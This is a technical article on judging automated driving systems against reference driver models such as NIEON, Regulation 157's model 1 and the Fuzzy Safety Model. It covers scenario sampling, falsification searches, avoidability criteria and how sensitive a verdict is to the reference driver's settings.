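Scenarios that NIEON always passes or always fails cannot distinguish a good ADS from a bad one, so Waymo avoids having too many of them. Its engineers check for this by varying NIEON's response time and testing whether its failure rate in each group of scenarios changes significantly. If it doesn't change significantly, they add scenarios. The resulting set is efficient for comparing two drivers.

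The 35 groups average about 370 scenarios each. Ties aside, an ADS exactly as good as NIEON would fall behind in about half of the groups by chance, depending on which scenarios they contained. Passing all of them is therefore strong evidence of a real lead over NIEON on this set. But Waymo keeps the set fixed to compare releases and can also use it to test individual changes during development. Software that engineers have improved using a set of scenarios tends to do better on them than on new ones.

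Kusano and colleagues also checked the set against new driving. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the ADS was responding to somebody else's mistake, all from drives where a test driver had taken over. The set did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent), and 46 of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing kinds of scenario. The uncovered share is large for such a carefully built set, which suggests that missing kinds of scenario are a bigger problem than too few samples of the known ones.

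### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists have combined sampling with the logics for comparing runs. In statistical model checking, a program simulates a system many times, checks a formula on each run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) introduced HyperPCTL*, a logic for statements about the probability that several runs together satisfy a condition. The paper also gave a method for testing these statements, in which each sample is a group of runs, such as a pair. Its four case studies are from computing, including an encryption program that leaks information through its timing.

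Das and Prabhakar simulated two robots moving at random on a grid and tested whether their probability of colliding within three or eight steps was at most 0.5. The largest grid was 10 by 10, which gives 200 states. Their method needed between 8 and about 8,800 pairs of paths, depending on the grid and the permitted error, and took under eight seconds. Their implementation of the 2019 paper's method had not reached an answer after 30 minutes in the cases where the robots could not meet. Sampling never lists the states, so its computing time depends on the length and number of the runs, and it can be used on much larger systems.

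The 1 per cent error that Das and Prabhakar permit is an average over all the collision probabilities that would break the rule, each weighted by how plausible it seemed beforehand. They treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If we apply their test with a limit of 0.1 per cent, it accepts a system after 128 runs without a failure, whereas the 3/n rule requires 3,000. A system that fails in 0.2 per cent of runs, twice the limit, would pass at least 77 per cent of the time. The average error stays below 1 per cent because nearly all the systems it covers have much higher collision probabilities and fail quickly. For driving, the weights would have to be concentrated on small crash probabilities.

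Ahmadian and Torfah replace "for every run" and "there is a run" with averages and worst cases, in a logic called QHL. The average rule then becomes a statement about the mean of a − r, and pointwise dominance a statement about its maximum. For a mean, a standard inequality gives the number of samples in advance:

N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where a and b are here the smallest and largest possible values, ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. The difference between two drivers lies between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes 7.4 million pairs. The usual approximation, applied to the table of cut-ins, gives about 15,000. The inequality is so demanding because it allows for drivers who disagree in every scenario, whereas these two disagree in 40 of 10,000. For a maximum, no sample size fixed in advance is enough.

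The two runs in a pair also have to match. If the system is a black box, Ahmadian and Torfah draw runs at random and discard those that do not match the first. This would not work for cut-ins, because two random runs never start with exactly the same gap and speeds. They note that a simulator that can save and restore its state avoids the need to discard runs.

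## How are scenarios found in which the reference driver does better?

A random sample is mostly easy cut-ins and can miss a narrow band of counterexamples. Engineers can instead search for counterexamples, using the result of each simulated run to choose the next scenario. Computer scientists call this falsification because the aim is to show that a requirement is false.

### From a verdict to a score

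If a search learns only that the ADS avoided a crash at a gap of 40 metres, it has no way to determine whether 39 or 41 metres would bring the ADS closer to one. Falsification tools therefore calculate a run's robustness, which measures how far the run is from breaking the requirement. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) credits this measure with making falsification by optimisation possible.

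Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, which applies the "always" and "eventually" of LTL to measured quantities such as distance. The robustness of "the gap is always above zero" is the smallest gap during the run. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian's centre. One simulated run came within 1.91 metres, so its robustness was −0.59. The search looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness, and any value below zero is a violation.

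Suppose the ADS waits 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², as in the earlier crash log. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs a gap of 23.3 metres to avoid a crash, and model 1 needs 21.0 metres. A driver's spare distance is the smallest gap during the run or, if the driver crashes, the starting gap minus the gap the driver needs, which is negative.

A plain crash search minimises the ADS's spare distance. This distance is −1.3 metres at a gap of 22 metres and −13.3 metres at a gap of 10, so the search moves towards the shortest gap in the scenario space, where model 1 crashes too. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift in programs that generate scenarios by maximising collisions. A literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), mentions a search that counted every collision as critical, although the pedestrian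 was responsible for some of them.

### A score that includes the reference driver

The obvious comparative score is the reference driver's spare distance minus the ADS's, restricted to scenarios where the reference driver stays safe. It removes the hopeless cut-ins, but it has a flaw:

| Starting gap | Model 1's spare distance | ADS's spare distance | Difference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
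| 10 m | −11.0 m | −13.3 m | Excluded | −11.0 |
| 20 m | −1.0 m | −3.3 m | Excluded | −1.0 |
| 22 m | 1.0 m | −1.3 m | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 26 m | 5.0 m | 2.7 m | 2.3 | −2.7 |
| 30 m | 9.0 m | 6.7 m | 2.3 | −6.7 |

The difference is the same at 22 metres, where only the ADS crashes, and at 26 metres, where nobody does. A search that maximises it may settle on a cut-in in which the ADS merely stops closer to the other car. The combined score in the last column avoids this. With r for the reference driver's spare distance and a for the ADS's, it is

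min(r, −a).

This is above zero only in a counterexample, where the reference driver has room left and the ADS does not. It peaks at a gap of about 22.2 metres.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) ran a comparative search in aviation. It compared a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, with its predecessor, TCAS. The program ran two simulators side by side, one for each system. Its reward was the miss distance under TCAS minus the miss distance under ACAS X, plus a fixed bonus if only ACAS X failed. If the bonus is large enough, it corrects the flaw in using the difference alone. Other terms in the reward favoured likely pilot behaviour, so that the search would not just find bizarre manoeuvres.

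They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. These paths included 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 of the starting situations. When they searched for near-collisions that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, they found 39, from 22 situations. Neither system is therefore better in every situation, although ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions in large sets of simulated encounters.

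The two simulators shared a random seed, but, as with simulated road users, that does not guarantee that the pilots flew identically in both.

### How the main search methods work

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that robustness is generally neither smooth nor single-peaked, so most falsification tools use methods that don't require gradients.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators and scenarios with few parameters, and it needs only one score per run. After each run, the program fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of every untested scenario and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then runs a scenario whose predicted score is promising or uncertain. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) applies Bayesian optimisation to two scenarios, using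 scores such as the distance between road users, but without a reference driver.

The statistical model usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, but this fails wherever a driver switches manoeuvre. For example, when the Fuzzy Safety Model is the reference driver, the starting gap is 30 metres and the other car drifts across at 0.36 m/s, the modelled driver passes it with under two metres to spare. At 0.37 m/s, the driver brakes and ends up about eight metres behind. A smooth curve through those two scores is wrong on both sides of the jump.

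Evolutionary search handles jumps better because it only needs to rank scenarios. It keeps a population of cut-ins, discards those with poor scores, and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest. *PAFOT* (2024) uses this method on manoeuvres that move other vehicles around a grid of nine positions centred on the ego vehicle. Evolutionary search needs many runs, and the population often crowds around one failure. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by first searching for conflicts, then altering those scenarios to cause collisions. On Baidu's Apollo software, this method found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable.

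In reinforcement learning, a program controls the merging car moment by moment and learns from a reward. It can find manoeuvres that nobody described in advance with a few parameters, such as a feint followed by hard braking. The method needs a simulator that the program can step through and restart many thousands of times, and learning stalls if nearly every run earns the same reward. The merging car must also treat both drivers alike, as in a game-based proof.

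A differentiable simulator can calculate how the score changes with every parameter at once. In the cut-in, the combined score rises by one metre for each extra metre of gap up to the peak, then falls at the same rate, so a gradient method moves directly to the peak. The calculation takes little compute even if the parameters are the merging car's position at every tenth of a second. But the simulator, the ADS and the reference driver must all be differentiable, or have differentiable substitutes, and production software rarely is. The slopes also don't indicate a nearby jump like the one at 0.37 m/s.

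Every search method has trouble in regions where the score is flat. Many simulators stop at contact, so the engineer has to estimate from the impact speed how much more distance the car needed to avoid the collision. At any gap below 11.5 metres, model 1 hits the other car at the full closing speed of 36 km/h before its brakes come on. The combined score is therefore −6.6 at all those gaps, and a gradient method that starts there has no slope to follow. Letting the simulated cars pass through each other restores the slope, provided that the ADS software keeps driving normally.

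### What counts as avoidable in published searches

Few published searches use a reference driver like those in Regulation 157, so "avoidable" has several meanings. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the same path planner avoids it. They compared a two-step search, which looks for a collision and then for a configuration that avoids it, with a joint search for both. The joint search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes when the two-step search found none, because the two-step search could settle on crashes too severe for any configuration to avoid. Including avoidability in the search score therefore works better than filtering out unavoidable crashes afterwards.

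Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, simulated a simple planner at junctions, 15,000 times for each type of traffic scene. After each crash, they restarted the simulation from two seconds before it and tried up to 100 other settings of the planner. If none avoided the crash, they handed over to a separate driving program trained to avoid collisions. When the other cars' behaviour was varied, the crossing scene produced 235 crashes. Other settings avoided 102 of these, the separate program avoided another 53, and neither avoided the remaining 80. Some of the unavoidable crashes involved a car that left its course and drove at the planner's car. The planner's car never exceeded 2 m/s, so these proportions cannot be applied to motorways.

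Trying many settings favors the comparison driver, because a setting that avoids one crash may cause others. Nishiyama and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for their own planner. Retuning can also be too lenient to the ADS. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that if the fault lies in perception or in the planner's logic, there may be no setting that avoids the crash. The crash then counts as unavoidable even if a careful driver would have avoided it.

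Other tests are based on what was physically possible. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and guided it away from crashes that no braking or steering could prevent. Its scenarios caused crashes in 89.3 per cent of runs, compared with 83.1 per cent for the best of seven earlier methods. These runs used three simple learned controllers that received only four numbers about their surroundings. In a separate set of 100 left-turn scenarios, the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator crashed in 11, compared with 9 for scenarios from KING, an earlier gradient method.

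Their test assumes that drivers react instantly. In our cut-in, a driver who braked at model 1's full 7.59 m/s² with no delay would need 6.6 metres instead of 21.0. Many crashes that a driver who reacted instantly could avoid are therefore unpreventable under Regulation 157.

Simpler tests can be more misleading. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had five metres of room to the side or enough clear road to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare. Taken literally, this includes a collision with a car that cuts in one metre ahead, because the lane was clear a second earlier. *Teach-to-Crash* calls the result weak evidence. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if the camera and lidar both detected the other road user in at least 90 per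 cent of the last 60 frames. But a car in the next lane can be visible throughout and still cut in too late for anyone to stop.

Zhou's 2025 search over scenarios based on Chinese crashes did not test whether the crashes it found were avoidable. The program looked for the lowest time to collision and sometimes accepted a less dangerous scenario to move away from one cluster of crashes. In 11,000 tests of Apollo, 23.02 per cent ended in a crash, compared with 13.47 per cent for an evolutionary search and 4.37 per cent for random choice. However, some of the 60,480 possible scenarios start with conditions such as a 13.5-metre gap and a closing speed of 11 m/s. By model 1's formula for the critical gap, a driver who began reacting at the start would crash in at least 2 per cent of the possible scenarios. These could account for around half of the crashes in the random tests.

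Mei and colleagues come closer to using a reference driver. They use a rule-based expert driver to judge which generated scenarios are solvable, then retrain the generator to prefer those. They do this to train driving software, which needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps with their method than with a baseline.

Tran and colleagues found scenarios without a search by simulating the careful driver, with model 1's delays and braking, over a grid of cases in which an oncoming car makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle. They then tested real driving software on cases just inside the boundary of what this driver can avoid. The systems were Autoware, a version of Autoware with an added emergency brake, and six learned driving agents. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision, all in scenarios where the careful driver avoids one. In one scenario, a car began a U-turn at 10 km/h when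 Autoware was 35 metres away in the next lane, travelling at 40 km/h, and Autoware hit it in all three runs. In every scenario at least one system avoided a collision, so the standard was achievable.

Testing near the boundary works well for an ADS that is slightly too slow, like ours, whose counterexamples begin at 21.0 metres. Such testing would miss a fault that appears only in easy scenarios.

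### Confirming a counterexample

One counterexample proves that pointwise dominance fails in the simulator for that reference driver and software version. The engineer still has to rule out a simulator error. *ICSFuzz* (2024) found that collision detectors in driving simulators can miss collisions. If the detector misses a collision by the reference driver, the result is a false counterexample.

A track test can check the ADS's half of the comparison with the reference driver. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes 1,294 simulated encounters between a car running Apollo and a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. About 2 per cent of the simulated runs broke the distance requirement. The team then chose two failures and five safe or marginal cases and ran them 23 times with a real car and a dummy at a Californian test site. Five of the eight runs of the simulated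 failures were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 other runs were safe.

The closest approach also varied between track runs, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs of the same marginal case, partly because someone had to trigger the dummy by hand. That is far too much variation for our cut-in, where the band of counterexamples is only 2.3 metres wide. The best candidate for a track test is the cut-in with the highest combined score, which has a gap of about 22.2 metres and tolerates an error of about a metre in either direction. After the test, engineers should measure the actual gap and speeds and simulate the reference driver again with those values, because if the gap was really 20.8 metres, for example, model 1 would have crashed as well.

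### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues state that when their search finds no near-collision, either none is possible from that starting situation or the search missed one. The guided search in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found 73 collisions in 4.7 hours, while an exhaustive search found 271 in 64 hours. The guided search found collisions more than three times as fast, but it found only about a quarter as many.

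The 3/n rule does not apply when a search program finds no scenarios in which the reference driver does better, because the program chose which scenarios to test and may have spent most of its runs in one small part of the scenario space. Engineers can also test a separate random sample. If that sample contains no such scenarios either, the rule gives an upper bound on how often they occur, and the search adds evidence about the parts of the space it covered.

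A random sample can also show how much a successful search missed. Zhou reports that the adaptive search covered 96.83 per cent of crash scenarios, but that is a share of only the crashes that at least one of the four compared methods found. The random tests suggest that the space contains about 2,600 crashes. The published figures conflict on how many of these the search found. Its crash rate implies about 2,500, but the coverage figures for the other methods imply that all four together found only about 1,900. The search found about 95 or about 70 per cent of the estimated total, depending on which figure is right.

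Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list when to stop testing among the field's unsolved problems. For a space as small as Zhou's, engineers could run all 60,480 scenarios, 5.5 times as many tests as the search used. Even then, finding no counterexamples would rule them out only at the grid points. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, our ADS has counterexamples only between gaps of 8.8 and 9.6 metres, and a grid with one-metre steps can skip that band. Ruling out counterexamples between the points still requires a smoothness bound, which nobody has for most driving software.

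## How much does the verdict depend on the reference driver's settings?

Small changes to model 1's settings, which all the searches and samples so far have held fixed, can reverse a verdict. In the cut-in where the ego vehicle travels at 60 km/h and the gap closes at 10 m/s, model 1 needs a gap of 21.0 metres to avoid a collision. If the modelled driver starts braking 0.1 seconds later, the gap closes by another metre first, so the boundary between preventable and unpreventable moves to 22.0 metres. If instead the driver brakes at 6.0 m/s² rather than 7.6, still taking 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, the boundary moves to about 22.7 metres.

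An ADS near the boundary can therefore pass or fail depending on the reference driver's settings, with no change to its software. The ADS that brakes late but hard, starting after 1.5 seconds and reaching 9 m/s² in 0.2 seconds, needs a gap of 21.5 metres in this cut-in. The table gives the gap that model 1 needs under nine combinations of settings, and the verdict on that ADS under each. The strongest braking setting, 8.3 m/s², is the annex's other figure, 0.85 g.

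| Delay before braking | Braking at 6.0 m/s² | Braking at 7.6 m/s² | Braking at 8.3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 s | 21.7 m, passes | 20.0 m, fails | 19.4 m, fails |
| 1.15 s (annex) | 22.7 m, passes | 21.0 m, fails | 20.4 m, fails |
| 1.25 s | 23.7 m, passes | 22.0 m, passes | 21.4 m, fails |

The ADS passes four times and fails five times. With the annex's braking, the ADS would pass if the reference driver's delay were only 0.06 seconds longer than the annex's.

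A longer delay moves the boundary in proportion to the closing speed v, whereas weaker braking moves it roughly in proportion to v². At 20 m/s, the extra 0.1 seconds moves the boundary by 2 metres and the weaker braking moves it by 7. Weaker braking also makes the two-second threshold more harmful. A driver who waits for that threshold and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits any car they are closing on at more than about 74 km/h, however far ahead that car pulled in. With the annex's braking, the limit is about 93 km/h.

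The wandering zone matters too. If it extended 0.475 metres from the centre of the lane instead of 0.375, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s would leave it 0.1 seconds later, and model 1 would lose another metre. At 0.5 m/s, the loss would be two metres.

Some settings in the Fuzzy Safety Model barely affect this boundary but have a large effect on the model's other behaviour. Regulation 157 sets comfortable braking at 4 m/s², whereas the Joint Research Centre used 3 m/s² in its tests. In this cut-in, the shortest gap the model can handle is 18.1 metres with either setting, because the model already brakes as hard as it can at that distance. But with the 3 m/s² setting, it starts to slow gently at a gap of 59.6 metres instead of 48.1 metres, so it brakes more often for cars that never pull in.

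### Thirty-eight near-crashes on American roads

Finding out which settings resemble a careful person requires comparing the models with people. Olleja and colleagues did this by putting the regulation's two models in the place of drivers who had narrowly avoided a crash. They used recordings from SHRP2, an American study that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers and recorded their everyday driving for up to three years.

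The 38 cut-ins remained after several rounds of selection. A database filter returned 685 events, only three of them crashes. An earlier master's project had time to review only 209 near-crashes, so it took the first 209 with usable data. It kept 51, dropping events at very low speed or on curved roads, events in which the driver steered instead of braking, events that were not really dangerous, and events with poor data. It also dropped events in which reviewers had noted distraction as a factor. Olleja and colleagues then removed 11 events in which the video did not show the other car clearly enough, and two in which they could not identify when the driver began to brake.

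For each remaining event, they marked the other car's position in the video and reconstructed its path. They removed the human driver's reaction by holding the ego vehicle's speed constant from the moment its deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s². Each model then took control at the point where it would brake, while the other car repeated its recorded path. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision, so only those 24 can be used to test whether a model prevents a crash.

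| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 (79%) | 10 (26%) |
| Median difference from the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still wholly in its own lane at that moment | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 never braked in four of the events, and none of those ended in a crash. In three of them, the time to collision was still above two seconds when the delay ended, and it then rose because the other car sped up. In the fourth, the ego vehicle was already passing the other car.

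Model 1 crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a reaction, or 12.5 per cent. With so few events, its true crash rate in similar conflicts could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent. The delay is better established, because a difference that consistent would rarely arise by chance.

Olleja and colleagues give two reasons for model 1's late braking. The model detects a cut-in only from the other car's position, not its sideways speed, and its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. A car that crosses at 3 m/s has moved a full lane before model 1 begins to brake, whereas a person would see the sudden swerve and react sooner.

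The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, can react too early. It predicts whether the two paths will cross and reacts even if the predicted collision is several seconds away. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car two lanes over. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time until it reaches the ego vehicle's path. Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), proposes recognising a lane change from position and sideways speed together, based on data from 1,073 lane changes near Gothenburg.

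The people in the sample may not be typical careful drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with 32 per cent of licensed American drivers, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. The study also found its events partly through signs such as hard braking, so it probably missed risky drivers who never braked, and the researchers had removed distracted drivers. Olleja and colleagues say these biases act in opposite directions.

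The hard-braking trigger probably also left out drivers who saw the cut-in coming and slowed gently, since their drives would not have looked like near-crashes. If so, the humans in the sample braked later than careful drivers do, and the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes less prematurely than the median of 0.7 seconds suggests. Including only events in which the human avoided a crash also biases the crash count against any model, though probably not by much, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes.

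### Ninety-nine cut-ins on German motorways

The Joint Research Centre had already looked for early, gentle braking in everyday traffic. Its paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* gives three examples from the highD drone recordings of drivers who began to slow a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking.

The paper compares four simulated drivers. Two are model 1 and the Fuzzy Safety Model. The third is based on the regulation's cut-in formula and brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, and the fourth follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules mentioned earlier. The researchers first picked the 99 most severe cut-ins in highD, those in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less and the ego vehicle was a car that kept its lane. Since highD contains no crashes, a model that crashes in one of these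 cut-ins has wrongly classed it as unpreventable.

They then took 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes without touching the lane markings, so any braking for the other vehicle was needless.

| Simulated driver | Cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs in which it braked needlessly (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 9 | 3 |
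| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In every cut-in that model 1 or the formula classed as unpreventable, the real driver avoided the crash without braking harder than 3 m/s². They did this by slowing early, which neither model does.

Model 1 therefore failed in 9 per cent of the German cut-ins and 8 per cent of the American ones. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies may not have used the same model 1. The driver in the Joint Research Centre's version notices a car that moves sideways slowly later, so some of the nine failures may come from this interpretation rather than the annex's text.

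The Fuzzy Safety Model braked needlessly for 6.5 per cent of neighbouring vehicles, but usually gently. RSS braked needlessly much less often but much harder, which is more likely to surprise the driver behind. The Joint Research Centre, which had designed the Fuzzy Safety Model, concluded that it was the most suitable of the four. The Centre tested the version with comfortable braking at 3 m/s². The researchers did not calibrate any of the models, because highD has no crashes and, in their view, no fixed model can represent a careful driver perfectly under all conditions.

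The paper also uses the Fuzzy Safety Model to rate how hard a preventable cut-in is. A cut-in is difficult if CFS, the model's measure of imminent danger, rises above 0.9. It is easy if PFS, the measure of how far the gap falls short of careful driving, stays below 0.85. With the regulation's settings, our cut-in is difficult at starting gaps from about 18 to 24 metres, medium up to about 45 metres and easy beyond. Setting comfortable braking at 3 m/s² moves these limits by less than two metres.

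Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) checked this rating in a series of cut-in tests. They report that the tests were feasible and that the model effectively sorted preventable cut-ins by difficulty. An authority that can run only a few tests can use such a rating to include some hard ones. But the rating does not show which cut-ins a careful person could handle without crashing, because the model itself is used to classify them as preventable or not.

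### Two ways to be wrong

If the reference driver is too weak, bad systems can meet the requirement. An ADS that copied the Joint Research Centre's version of model 1 would satisfy pointwise dominance but crash in nine German cut-ins that ordinary drivers handled with moderate braking. Olleja and colleagues argue that a reference driver should at least avoid every crash that a competent and careful person avoids, which model 1 fails to do.

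A reference driver that anticipates too much can set a standard that no person could meet. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts within its lane and then suddenly cuts in. Suppose that our slower car is 35 metres ahead when it drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 0.4 m/s for 0.9 seconds, without leaving the wandering zone. Two seconds after the drift began, it cuts in. By then the Fuzzy Safety Model has already slowed by about 3 m/s in response to the drift, so it easily avoids the crash. A careful person would have ignored the drift. When the car cut in, that person would have 15 metres left and would have to start braking within about 0.55 seconds, even at model 1's full strength. The crash therefore counts as preventable under the Fuzzy Safety Model, although hardly anybody could have prevented it.

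A machine could still meet the demand. An ADS that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and reaches 9 m/s² in 0.2 seconds needs only 11.5 metres, so it avoids the crash without anticipating anything. An authority may reasonably want that level of safety, but it should say that it is asking for more than a competent and careful human driver would achieve.

Olleja and colleagues also worry that an ADS that brakes whenever the Fuzzy Safety Model does would annoy its passengers and surprise other drivers. The Joint Research Centre replies that the model sets a minimum result, which a manufacturer may reach with any control strategy. The Joint Research Centre is right about the rule, since an ADS can pass without copying the 15,782 needless reactions. But Olleja warns in the thesis that developers may treat the models as the target, even though the regulation offers them only as guidance.

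### Disputes over the settings

In 2021, while the drafters were considering the Fuzzy Safety Model, the international association of car makers (OICA) and the European association of parts suppliers (CLEPA) objected to parts of the proposal. The list of drafting papers for the United Nations regulation includes their observations of 16 April on the European Commission's "alternative approach" to assessing performance, a paper of 9 June on anticipatory behaviour and higher speeds, and two papers of 8 July, one on feasible decelerations and the other called "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model".

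In May, the Commission and its Joint Research Centre replied to OICA in *Alternative assessment of ALKS performance* (2021), which discusses using additional scenarios and rating scenarios by difficulty. The drafters eventually kept both models and made them optional guidance, but the listed sources don't establish that the objections caused this.

These papers address the settings that matter most in the calculations above. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, braking at 7.6 rather than 6.0 m/s² reduces the gap needed by seven metres, so it matters a lot how much braking a manufacturer can count on. Anticipation matters even more, because it determines whether the reference driver is already slowing when the conflict begins.

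Waymo faces the same choice with NIEON. Its engineers set a shorter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. A small change in response time can change the verdict. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the car brakes at a full 8 m/s² as soon as its driver responds. A driver who responds after 1.0 second needs 18.8 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. A driver who responds after 0.8 seconds stops 1.4 metres short. An ADS that responds after 0.95 seconds hits the pedestrian, so it passes if the reference driver's response time is 1.0 second and fails if it is 0.8 seconds.

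The quicker setting reflects a judgement about how much protection pedestrians deserve. People do not necessarily respond faster to a pedestrian than to a car, so data on human response times alone cannot justify the difference. The judgement is defensible, but it makes the reference driver a safety target rather than a description of how careful people drive.

Olleja describes NIEON as partly superhuman even without the shift, and warns that such a standard could delay systems that would already reduce harm overall. Olleja also considers NIEON better at setting the start of the response time, because it bases the start on when events depart from what a driver would expect, while Model 1 uses the moment a car crosses a fixed line.

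### Publishing a range, using a family, or choosing a percentile

The simplest remedy is to publish the verdict for a range of settings, as in the table at the start of this section. This leaves the standard equally strict, but it distinguishes an ADS that passes under all nine combinations from one that passes under four, which a single verdict does not.

Testing several versions of the reference driver also takes little computing time. The ADS's drive does not depend on the reference driver's settings, so engineers need to simulate it only once per scenario. At the speed of Warner and colleagues' truck simulations, about 47 seconds per run, 10,000 cut-ins take 130 hours. If one run of model 1 takes a hundredth of a second, nine versions of it add 15 minutes. Searching for counterexamples takes more time. The score that guides the search depends on the reference driver, so each version may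 need its own search.

An authority could also extend the earlier idea of matching two reference drivers, and require the ADS to avoid every crash that any driver in a larger family avoids. If the family consists of the nine versions above, the ADS must cope with a gap of 19.4 metres, the smallest in the table. In this cut-in, the quickest and hardest-braking driver avoids every crash that the others avoid, so simulating that one is enough. If some drivers brake while others swerve or pass ahead, engineers have to simulate all of them, and the combined standard may be more than any one driver could meet.

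Olleja raises a related problem with combining several criteria. Suppose a standard requires drivers to be among the best fifth in each of response time, following distance and braking. If the three were unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of drivers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would meet all of them. They are probably correlated, so the share would be larger, but still well below a fifth.

Using a family of driver models can also make the standard more lenient. If the ADS has to avoid only the crashes that every member avoids, the boundary in the table moves to 23.7 metres, and an ADS slower than model 1 could pass. Testing against "nine careful drivers" can therefore be stricter or more lenient, depending on whether a crash counts as preventable when any one of them avoids it or only when all nine do.

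The third remedy is to fix the reaction time at a percentile, as suggested earlier for random reaction times, here calibrated on measurements of attentive drivers. If an authority chooses the fastest fifth of those drivers, and they start braking within 0.95 seconds, the boundary in our cut-in moves from 21.0 to 19.0 metres. This takes no more computing than a single reference driver.

Engineers can postpone choosing the reference driver's reaction delay by calculating, for each crash of the ADS, the longest delay with which that driver would still have avoided it. Repeatedly halving a range of two seconds finds this delay to within 0.002 seconds in ten simulations. For a crash that began at a gap of 21.2 metres, it is 1.17 seconds. An authority can then apply any percentile of reaction delay without running more simulations. The method assumes that reacting sooner always helps, which is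 false in cut-ins where the safest choice is to keep going and pass.

It is hard to find the right drivers to measure. According to the thesis, model 1's values appear to come from a small sample in a Japanese driving simulator, whereas the Joint Research Centre's paper says the model's developers made extensive empirical observations. Even a large sample shows only what drivers did, and people often settle for driving that is good enough. The best fifth of recorded behaviour is therefore not the same as how the best fifth of drivers behave when they try their hardest. Olleja suggests instructing participants to drive carefully, or recording driving instructors as they demonstrate what they teach. Either would come closer to "competent and careful" than everyday traffic does, although neither can safely reproduce a real surprise at motorway speed.

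## Can a rule for a single drive replace the comparison?

If engineers could show from an ADS's own trace that it avoids every preventable crash, nobody would need to argue about a careful driver's reaction time. They would look for a condition on the ego vehicle alone, such as always keeping a certain distance, and prove once that a vehicle meeting it cannot have a preventable crash. Then they would only have to check the condition. Engineers call such a condition a safety envelope.

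The best-known safety envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because showing safety by test driving alone would take billions of miles. RSS turns the duty of care into formulas. This duty is the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

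### The safe distance and the proper response

A car that follows another must stay far enough back to stop even if the car ahead brakes hard. RSS sets this distance at

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_ahead),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take before it brakes, and a is the hardest it may accelerate in that time. It then brakes at b_own or more, while b_ahead is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car ahead. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

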